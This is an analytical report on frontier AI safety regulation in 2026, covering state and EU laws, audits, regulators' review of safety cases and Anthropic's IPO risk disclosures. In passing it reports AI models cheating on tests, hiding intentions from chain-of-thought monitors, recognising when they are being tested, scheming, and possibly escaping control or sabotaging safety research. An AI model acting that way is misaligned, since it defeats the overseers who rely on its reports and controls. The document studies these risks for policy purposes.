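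Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The House voted 110 to 0 for the bill (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the law "closely tracks" its predecessors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

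Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read the unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures, and assesses the company's internal controls, but can't order the developer to do anything. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general, who can sue, also receives the redacted copy and so will normally have seen less than the auditor.

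The audit also checks whether the developer followed the law and its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. If Larkfield's framework promises that two people will test its filters for two days, an auditor who confirms that they did can report full compliance, even though two days may be far too short to find the flaw that lets users spread a request over several conversations. Haddon-Cave found the same weakness in audits of military safety cases.

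Two California bills deal with auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. A certificate from a lenient body could therefore have weakened an injured person's claim. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. In September 2026, OpenAI backed four California bills on subjects including independent evaluation and auditor standards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four on 8 September. SB 53 changed so much in the legislature that early versions of SB 813 and AB 1405 shouldn't be relied on either.

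### The European Union's duty to reduce the risk

The EU's AI Act regulates the risk directly. Article 55 requires a company that supplies a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

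In the code's safety and security chapter, signatories commit to writing a framework and giving an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They also commit to sending the office a model report, normally by the time they put the model on the market. In the report, they explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and list foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. OpenAI's legal framework contains a very similar commitment.

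This report is the nearest thing in current law to a compulsory safety case, because it concerns one model, contains an argument, and goes to officials who can act on it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand further documents, test the model itself, require safeguards, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. But a developer can release the model before the office accepts its report, whereas Lord Cullen wanted offshore operators to wait for the regulator's acceptance before starting work.

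Signatories also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Even so, a lenient framework protects a developer less in Europe than in California, because the Commission can find that the developer followed its framework and still failed to reduce the risk as the Act requires.

### Why a duty to follow one's own rules favours vague ones

Suppose Larkfield's lawyers are deciding whether its framework should promise to suspend misused accounts "within an hour" or to take "appropriate action". The safety staff will do the same work either way. They expect to deal with 500 misused accounts a year and to miss the one-hour limit for 10 of them.

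If a court treated each late suspension as a separate violation, the precise sentence could cost Larkfield up to $10 million in California, or $28 million under New York's penalties ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine). Penalties depend on the seriousness of the violation, so a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a delay of a few minutes. But the vague sentence would probably cost nothing, so the lawyers will still prefer it, and the public will lose a promise that somebody could have checked.

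Developers can also avoid a duty by setting a threshold that no model will soon reach, or by weakening the framework later. The state laws require developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but they set no standard for the justification. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of a framework that SB 53 required, the law would have made the company explain the pledge's removal in February but would not have prevented it.

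Developers may also move precise rules into documents that the penalty doesn't cover. OpenAI put its 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts in a blog post, so breaking the rule is not obviously a failure to comply with the company's framework. The ban on false statements might still apply if OpenAI said it was following the rule when it wasn't. There is no sign that OpenAI chose a blog post to avoid the penalty, but the law gives every developer an incentive to do that.

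Companies do have reasons to be specific. Customers, employees and outside reviewers can reward a clear commitment, and vague rules may make it harder for a company to direct its own staff. But these reasons were not enough even before any state could penalise developers, when they wrote the vague frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

### Minimum contents and adequate safety

A list of required subjects, like California's, stops a developer from leaving out a whole danger or procedure but does much less to prevent vague wording. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a yearly outside report on whether a developer had followed its framework and where the framework needed more clarity and detail for anyone to tell. The outside verifier would also examine the developer's redactions and its statements to the public and to officials. The verifier would then criticize Larkfield's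 phrase "appropriate action" in the report, but Larkfield would face no penalty for the phrase itself.

Minimum standards would be stronger. A New York bill of 15 May 2026, also called *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require the new office to set them by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". For example, if the office required developers to suspend misused accounts within a day, Larkfield would gain nothing by writing a vaguer sentence, because that would itself break the rules. A figure like this could soon be out of date, but the bill would have the office review its standards every year.

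A duty to satisfy the regulator that a system is safe gives a developer a reason to write precisely. When the duty is only to follow a framework, the attorney general has to find a sentence that Larkfield broke, so the company benefits from having few clear sentences. If Larkfield had to show that L3 was safe enough, a vague document wouldn't be sufficient, and the company would want to state exactly how quickly it suspends accounts and produce the records to prove it.

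This stronger duty gives developers more reason to hide unfavourable evidence, which is part of Greenblatt's worry about safety cases, and it only works if the regulator can recognise a bad argument. Combining the two duties may work better than either alone. The law could set minimum standards for the procedures that officials understand well, and require an argument for safety where the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules.

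### Enforcement up to December 2026

New York and Illinois could not yet enforce their laws in 2026, and by December the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four months. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents, including the breach of Hugging Face.

A case under SB 53 would need to show that OpenAI failed to comply with its framework, made a materially false or misleading statement, or failed to publish or report something the law required. A failure to comply may be hard to prove, since the breach happened in a test, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework arguably did not cover. OpenAI also has a separate framework for its legal duties, so the parties could dispute which document counts. A false statement might be easier to prove if the company had described its monitoring as more complete than it was.

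Even if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the highest total penalty under SB 53 would be $80 million. The maximum for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and a smaller share for larger companies. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million. For a large American developer, the publicity and evidence from a lawsuit may well matter more than the fine.

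The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need a law about frontier AI to act. A company could break this ban by telling customers it used a safeguard when it did not. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company disobeys it. An inquiry is not a finding that anybody broke the law. It may be most useful to other readers for the records it uncovers, if the commission publishes them.

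### Proposals for stronger powers

Both leading developers have asked Congress for national rules. On 9 September, OpenAI called for common testing and assessment methods, compulsory monitoring for misalignment, and "alignment-evaluation gates" that a model would have to pass before deployment. It also wanted developers to give prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls. This would fill the gap in California's definition of a critical incident, because developers would have to report such events even if nobody was hurt. Stanciuc describes OpenAI's strategy as encouraging the states to build a common standard that Congress can later adopt.

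Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review them regularly. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it to the department.

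Under this draft, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend the model. The department could not stop L3 just because Larkfield's safety case was poor. It would need its own evidence that a disaster was likely soon, and the safety case might be poor because nobody had gathered such evidence.

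The proposals Amodei published on 30 November would go further. Mathur reported that they would let regulators block training and internal use as well as commercial release. Regulators could therefore act before a dangerous model existed, which matters when the model might cause harm inside the company or be stolen. The effect would depend on which risks counted as unacceptable. If the law didn't define these risks, a regulator could block almost any model or, under pressure, almost none.

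Anews reports that the common standards Altman and Brockman proposed the same day would limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. To cross the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that it can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Infocom reports that OpenAI has found this harder as models become more capable. A company therefore could not assume that its existing monitoring would be good enough for the next model.

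This puts the burden of argument on the developer, as the offshore rules did. But Altman and Brockman leave open what role governments would have. If developers only had to convince one another, the arrangement would be closer to a shared safety framework than to regulation. Altman and Brockman prefer to measure capability by perplexity, but OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that this measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without appearing to approach a limit. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

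### Would tougher rules protect the largest companies?

The companies making these proposals already lead the market, and critics of such rules suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Stanciuc remarks that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. Anthropic and OpenAI have large safety teams and relationships with outside evaluators, so a rule modelled on their practices would cost them little and might keep out a rival that works differently. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, so it could replace stricter state requirements with a national rule that a company helped to write.

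Defenders can point out that a small start-up would pay almost nothing because of the exemptions. California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", so SB 53 requires a framework only from large developers, and only they face its civil penalties. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

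The exemptions give less help to companies that are catching up, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders. If compliance cost each covered company $10 million a year, that would be 2 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.1 per cent for one earning $10 billion. The spending test in Anthropic's proposal could also cover a well-funded newcomer that has not sold anything yet.

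A model that can help build a biological weapon is just as dangerous when its developer is new to the market, so it makes more sense to lower the cost of meeting a safety standard than to weaken the standard or exempt newcomers from it. The leading companies' motives are a poor guide on this question. OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 and later pushed to toughen it, perhaps because it came to see the need for the law or because it wanted its rivals to bear the same costs.

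The objection is weak against a duty to publish a framework, which a company with $500 million in revenue can easily afford, but much stronger against a system of prior approval if the leading developers define what counts as safe. The New York bill on minimum standards offers some protection, because the office would have to consult academics, civil society and the attorney general as well as the developers. A rule that states the required outcome and lets a newcomer show that it meets it by a different method could also help.

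## How should a regulator test a safety case or framework?

A rule that sets a required outcome works only if someone can tell whether a developer has achieved it. The regulator knows the system less well than the developer does, and the developer chooses most of the evidence the regulator sees. The regulator can still test a safety case by following these steps in order: establish the claim and its scope, find the assumption the argument most depends on, check that the evidence concerns the model and setting in question, look for defeaters independently, ask what result would have changed the developer's mind, and set conditions and a date for revision. Outside reviewers have already tried most of these steps on documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

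### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose developers submit 100 safety cases, 30 of which have a fatal flaw, and reviewers always accept the sound ones. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of the flaws, they reject 18 flawed cases and accept the other 12 along with the 70 sound ones:

12 ÷ (70 + 12) ≈ 0.15

About 15 per cent of the accepted cases are still flawed. If the reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the flaws, 24 of the 94 accepted cases are flawed, or about 26 per cent. That is hardly better than the 30 per cent a regulator would get by accepting every case, yet the developer receives the same approval at either catch rate.

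The share of accepted cases that are flawed also depends on how many flawed cases developers submit. If only 10 in 100 submitted cases were flawed, about 4 per cent of the cases the better reviewers accepted would be flawed. A regulator that has no idea how many flawed cases it receives cannot tell how likely an approved case is to be flawed.

Flawed safety cases can get past good reviewers if developers can keep resubmitting them. Suppose developers reword a rejected case without fixing the flaw, submitting it up to three times in all, and new reviewers each time have a 60 per cent chance of catching the flaw. About 78 per cent of the flawed cases would get through, and 25 per cent of the accepted cases would be flawed. The regulator should therefore give each new group of reviewers the earlier findings and require the developer to show what it changed.

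A regulator needs a trial to estimate what share of flawed safety cases its reviewers catch, and it can run one by planting known flaws in practice cases. If the reviewers find 12 of 20, the best estimate of the catch rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 81 per cent. If 30 in every 100 cases submitted were flawed, a catch rate in that range would leave between 8 and 22 per cent of accepted cases flawed.

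### Fix the claim and its scope

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A team of six outsiders tested the case and described their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure but had trouble working out what its claims were.

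DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The case covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether "the AI model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything.

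A regulator should return a case with such gaps and ask the developer what harm the claim covers, which version of the model it applies to, with which tools and users, and which decision depends on it. If the regulator fills the gaps itself, the developer can later disown definitions it didn't choose. Returning the case also saves work. The reviewers note that with closer contact they could have rejected the case on grounds they found very early, and asked for the missing information before going further.

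*Safety cases for frontier AI* gives an example of a more precise claim, in which an imaginary developer counts a risk as unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or higher. Nobody could demonstrate today that a frontier model's risk is below that threshold, but a reviewer could at least see how far the evidence fell short.

Scope can also leave gaps between cases. DeepMind assesses misuse, automated research and misalignment separately, so it might not assess a harm that involves both a malicious user and a scheming model. The regulator should ask which document covers each danger the case leaves out.

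### Find the assumption that carries the most weight

A reviewer can find the assumption a safety case most depends on by removing each assumption in turn and checking whether the conclusion still follows. Most of DeepMind's case depended on the assumption that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. If a model could do severe harm without great stealth, low scores on stealth tests would be little evidence of safety.

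DeepMind supported the assumption partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, someone had access to a sensitive system and the ordinary checks failed, so the disaster did not require stealth.

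The CrowdStrike failure is the stronger of the two examples. Knight Capital lost less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion minimum for severe harm, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. But one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something cannot happen, and the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

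DeepMind had labelled its support for the claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. A regulator should check the material behind every such label, since anyone who read only the summary could also easily have missed the Nimrod team's worst hazard.

### Check that the evidence concerns this model and this setting

In other industries, a manufacturer can often use a supplier's safety evidence about a component. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to use DeepMind's safety case in the same way. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the software for its robots, which share a workspace with people.

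The case did not transfer because DeepMind's claim was about use inside Google, where the company could make assumptions about how well its own staff oversaw the model. A customer gets the model without that oversight. The harm threshold was also too high for RobotCorp, which wanted losses kept below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' figure for severe harm. Several defeaters remained unanswered as well.

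Barrett and colleagues say that DeepMind's "inability case" was arguably a control case, because it relied on oversight. It was probably a mixture of the two. DeepMind measured what the model could do, but how much ability would be dangerous depended on the strength of the oversight. A regulator can test such a case by asking whether its claim would still hold if somebody else ran the model. If it would not, the developer has to show that the controls will be in place wherever the model is.

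A safety case can also rely too heavily on evidence from a different model. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because it resembled Opus 4.5. METR's reviewers had private information about how training had changed, and in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) they thought the changes were too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

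Tests can also become outdated. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's finding on chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1, believed the newest automated test for expert-level weapons work dated from May 2026, when Anthropic released an earlier model. It urged the company to develop new tests with third parties. An old test can still give a correct result, but the regulator should ask what score would now separate a safe model from a dangerous one.

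Even a recent test of the right model may be weak evidence about real use. The DeepMind reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack the same ability in deployment. The safety case depended on the second claim.

### Look for defeaters independently

Reviewers who start from the developer's list of dangers tend to stay within it. Each member of the DeepMind review team first read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then worked out for itself how severe harm could occur. Two members each checked the logic of one branch, then criticised each other's work. The team also wrote three "counter-cases" (arguments that a safety case does not justify deployment). In one, the team argued that oversight designed for employees might fail for AI, because a model works faster,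 produces more than people can check, and may make the same mistake in many places at once.

Some defeaters are not in any document the developer hands over. To look for them, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, as described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). One item concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. A model penalised in training for revealing such intentions may learn to leave them out of its written reasoning.

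Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An honest company can be wrong about its own training, so a regulator should ask how it knows each important answer.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good, and a regulator with legal powers could require more interviews.

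Running some tests independently also helps. While measuring Opus 4.6, METR found 19 runs in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR didn't check the two models in the same way. Still, the cheating gave METR a reason, independent of Anthropic's own tests, to doubt how well Anthropic's training had worked.

### Ask what would have changed the developer's mind

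A regulator should ideally ask the developer, before the tests, to write down which results would stop a release. After the tests, the regulator can ask the same question and compare the answer with internal records.

Anthropic's reports did not make clear which results would have changed their conclusions, and in 2025 METR asked the company to identify that evidence. In 2026, METR found that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how much misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Anthropic had also made few falsifiable predictions about the long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

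Anthropic's main evidence that the model fell below a limit on its ability to act alone was a survey of 16 employees. Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all agreed, as many as 17 per cent of all staff might have disagreed (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05), and those staff could be the ones who had seen the model perform best.

Another document also had a problem with its survey evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. In an updated version of the review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that this was still true after Anthropic's planned revisions.

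METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own test results. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Its judgement of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was similar, and it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident (METR, 2026).

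A regulator that decides before release has no such evidence. It should therefore record separately whether it believes the system is safe and whether the developer has shown that it is. METR believed the system covered by the February report was safe, but found that the developer had not shown it. A regulator with only that report should have sent it back to the developer.

### Set conditions and an end date

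Inability arguments can stop being true because developers keep working to make their models more capable. The DeepMind reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so DeepMind had a commercial reason to build an ability that the safety case relied on the model lacking. The reviewers wanted the case to state what observations would invalidate it.

RobotCorp's draft case set such limits. It covered three months, and if the supplier replaced Gemini 2.5 with a newer version, the new agent could not add code to the product until the team had checked it again. When the team could not justify the original plan, it restricted the agent to one department, added controls, and narrowed the question to whether the company should invest in developing those controls further. A regulator has similar options between approval and rejection, such as allowing fewer users, fewer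 tools or only further testing.

For L3, a regulator could permit Larkfield to use the current version in the chat product for six months. The permission would lapse earlier if Larkfield retrained the model, gave it a new tool or learned that someone had got past the filters with less effort than its safety case predicted. The regulator can take these conditions from the assumptions in the safety case. METR suggested a condition of this kind for Opus 4.6. It wanted the report to state that it depended on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale, because part of Anthropic's argument would be much weaker if one began to.

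### Further tests for a framework

A framework covers models that do not exist yet, so the regulator has to test how the framework's rules would work. One test is whether anybody can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. The regulator could give two teams the wording of a threshold and the results for an old model, without revealing what the developer decided. If the teams often disagree about whether the model crossed the threshold, the wording leaves the decision to the developer. A threshold based on something that only the developer can measure, such as perplexity, also leaves the decision to the developer.

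If a model stays below DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will also be below the danger level. A regulator should ask how much ability models could gain between tests, and whether the alert threshold is low enough to allow for that gain.

The other test is how the company handles exceptions. Someone in the company may be able to postpone a test, waive a safeguard or decide that an alarming result doesn't count. The regulator should find out who that is, whether the person gains from an early release, and who else learns of the decision. It can also ask for a list of every exception in the past year. If a company releases many models and reports no exceptions, it may be strict, or it may not be keeping records.

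The power to demand scrutiny can also go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A framework that required outside review would have left less to the Trust's discretion.

A developer that sets its thresholds too high can pass both tests with a bad framework. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case must therefore justify the framework as well as show that the developer followed it. To do this, the developer must explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

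### What reviewers could see and publish

| Review | What the reviewers had | Verdict | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025, on sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal evidence, one staff interview | Risk low, with three significant and nine minor issues remaining | Could not verify Anthropic's estimates of training scale |
| METR, March 2026, on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, answers on more than two dozen points | Risk "very low but not negligible", with several weak subclaims | Anthropic could veto publication |
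| *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, April 2026 | Published documents, little contact with DeepMind | Important gaps for a high-risk decision | No access to internal safety analysis |
| METR, May 2026, on automated research | The report and further non-public material | Risk very low, but the report does not establish this | Relied partly on evidence from after release |
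| Barrett and colleagues, August 2026, on reusing the DeepMind case | The published case and the April review | A customer could not rely on it | An invented company, with little real evidence about its controls |

The DeepMind team needed only public documents to find serious problems, so lack of access is a poor excuse for not reviewing a case. But a reviewer would have needed access to discover that Anthropic's answer about its training was mistaken.

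Trade secrets need not prevent a review. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its Opus 4.6 report. METR read all five and said publicly that disclosing them would have had some downside for the company without adding much to readers' understanding of the risk. The DeepMind reviewers propose a similar general rule that a developer withholding evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

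The developer's control over publication is a bigger problem. METR reworded one minor point at Anthropic's request, and it says the change affected none of its main conclusions. But a veto can make reviewers cautious even if it is never used, and using it can leave the public with only the favourable reviews. METR had some protection because it could tell people that a review was under way, so they would have noticed if it never appeared. In future agreements, it wants developers to be able to remove only sensitive information. A regulator should protect genuine secrets but never need the developer's consent to publish a verdict.

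### Who should review, and who should pay?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker receives the result. A regulator can be both reviewer and decision-maker, or it can leave the review to a specialist body.

California is moving towards specialist bodies. Governor Newsom has signed both of the state's bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The recitals of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describe a system for certifying independent organisations that examine models for safety risks and recommend remedies. The order, issued on 18 September, also asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require external evaluators at AI companies and independent checks of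 safety frameworks, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

iXBT's *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* summarises proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI sent in October. Anthropic proposed that independent assessors examine developers' safety claims and publish the results. The assessors would have access to the most powerful models and internal information. A common fund run by the state would pay them, so that no assessor took money directly from the company under review.

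Paying assessors from a state fund would remove their most obvious reason to please a developer. But if developers could still choose their assessors, lenient assessors would get more work. The state should therefore assign assessors as well as pay them. It could finance the fund with a levy on large developers, as long as a company's contribution did not depend on the assessor's verdict.

OpenAI proposed separating compliance audits from technical assessments. An auditor would check every year whether a company had followed its published rules and the law. A technical assessor would examine the evidence for a model's safety and the strength of its safeguards whenever serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. The separation makes sense because the two jobs require different skills and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. But if the developer decides when a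 serious risk has arisen, it can put off the technical assessment by finding none. A fixed schedule would help, and Anthropic's proposal of risk reports at least every six months could provide one.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and one of the proposals TheWrap lists would make this compulsory. An embedded evaluator can compare the safety case with daily practice. In early 2026, for example, METR urged Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, a programming tool, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. An embedded evaluator would not have to wait for the next report to see whether Anthropic did so.

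However, evaluators who work alongside a developer's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and those the developer invited may want to be invited back. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research provides some protection, since Apollo may tell readers what OpenAI refused to show it. A second team that stays outside the company and reads only the safety case would add more. If each team independently caught 60 per cent of fatal flaws, together they would catch 84 per cent, and the share of accepted cases with fatal flaws would fall from 15 to about 6 per cent.

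### Finding and using enough reviewers

*Safety cases for frontier AI* named review capacity as one of the main obstacles to using the method. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round. If a regulator received 30 cases a year and each needed two such rounds, it would need 20 full-time reviewers. A government could pay for that many, but it might struggle to find them. The DeepMind team combined experience in safety engineering, machine learning, model testing and governance, and some members had never worked on a safety case.

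Reviews can be quicker. METR sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks after receiving its report on Opus 4.6. But METR already knew the format from the previous year, and the model was already in public use, so its release did not depend on the review.

A regulator with too few reviewers should return incomplete cases immediately and spend most of its time on the assumption that each case's safety argument most depends on. It should not approve cases automatically when a deadline passes, because automatic approval catches no flaws and rewards developers for submitting cases that take a long time to read.

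The official who signs the decision also needs to understand the safety case, which is harder to ensure now that AI can write a fluent one that nobody fully understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that officials show they can explain the argument, trace its reasoning, predict how it would change if some evidence weakened, challenge it and say how to revise it. Officials would also list what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it. One suggested test is to give the official a plausible but faulty argument written by AI. Barrett and colleagues have not tried these tests, so nobody knows whether officials who pass make better decisions. The list is worth adopting anyway, because it takes little effort and shows where the official is relying on someone else's judgement.

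### Who is responsible after approval?

Approval can make a system less safe if the developer treats it as the end of its responsibility. Larkfield's engineers might stop looking for ways round the filters once the regulator had accepted their case, and after an accident the company could cite the approval in its defence. Approval also weakens the regulator's incentive to find flaws, because any flaw found afterwards is evidence of its own mistake, and it may be slow to withdraw permission.

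To avoid this, the regulator should let the developer write the case. Reviewers need their own analysis of how harm could occur, but only to test the developer's. If they supply a missing argument, they have partly written the case and can no longer judge it impartially. The DeepMind reviewers did fill some gaps, which was reasonable for a research exercise, but they too recommend that organisations write their own cases and take responsibility for them.

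When a regulator approves a system, it can state that it found no sufficient reason to refuse, list what it checked and what it could not check, and add that the developer remains responsible for the system's safety. Approval should not protect the developer from lawsuits. An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers some of that protection. The developer should also have to report any new defeater, even one that its own staff find the day after approval.

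Officials who did not make the original decision should handle renewals and complaints, since they have less reason to defend it. Anthropic's submission to California would also let the attorney general ask a court to suspend a model's deployment, internal use or further development if an independent assessment confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The court could then stop a dangerous model even if the body that had approved it was reluctant to admit a mistake.

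## How should an investor read a developer's safety documents?

Investors in a frontier developer can lose money when its safety measures fail, and also when they work and hold back a product. Investors need to know how a safety decision would affect sales, and which of the company's statements could make it liable if they were false. Anthropic's prospectus is the best place to start, because the company wrote it for investors and is liable for errors in it.

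### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus. In a September draft, risks took up roughly 80 of 261 pages, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

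The length of a developer's list of risks means little by itself. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly list many risks. An investor should look for statements that a company without a serious safety problem would be much less likely to include. Suppose an investor puts the chance of such a problem at 20 per cent. If 95 per cent of developers with a serious problem would warn that their safeguards may fail, and so would 90 per cent of developers without one, reading that warning should raise the estimate only to 21 per cent. If 30 per cent of developers with a serious problem would make some more specific admission, and only 5 per cent of the others would, reading that admission should raise the estimate from 20 to 60 per cent.

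According to UA.News, Anthropic acknowledged in an amendment to its prospectus that it had not always promptly noticed sharp accelerations in its model development, and that it might miss them again. This admission weakens any promise tied to Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, because the company can respond only if it knows that a model has crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was also frank about testing, and in the September draft it called models' possible awareness of being tested "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the public version, in which the company wrote that its ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" as they get better at concealing their aims. Anthropic's models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage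 the work meant to detect it. Flaws could pass into later models and be hard to find there, and new models might arrive too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate, or that it would correctly identify the abilities it should restrict. It may discover some abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026).

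Developers make these judgement calls under commercial pressure. In the September draft, Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. An investor can infer that a long delay would be expensive and that the company has a strong incentive to conclude that a model is safe.

The draft had no figure for spending on safety. Anthropic had said elsewhere that safety work used about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power in one sample week in July, but one week is a small sample and the figure leaves out salaries. thezvi thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the public filing, which he notes mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that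 the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. That omission is normal because a prospectus is written for people buying shares, but an investor who cares about public harm needs other documents.

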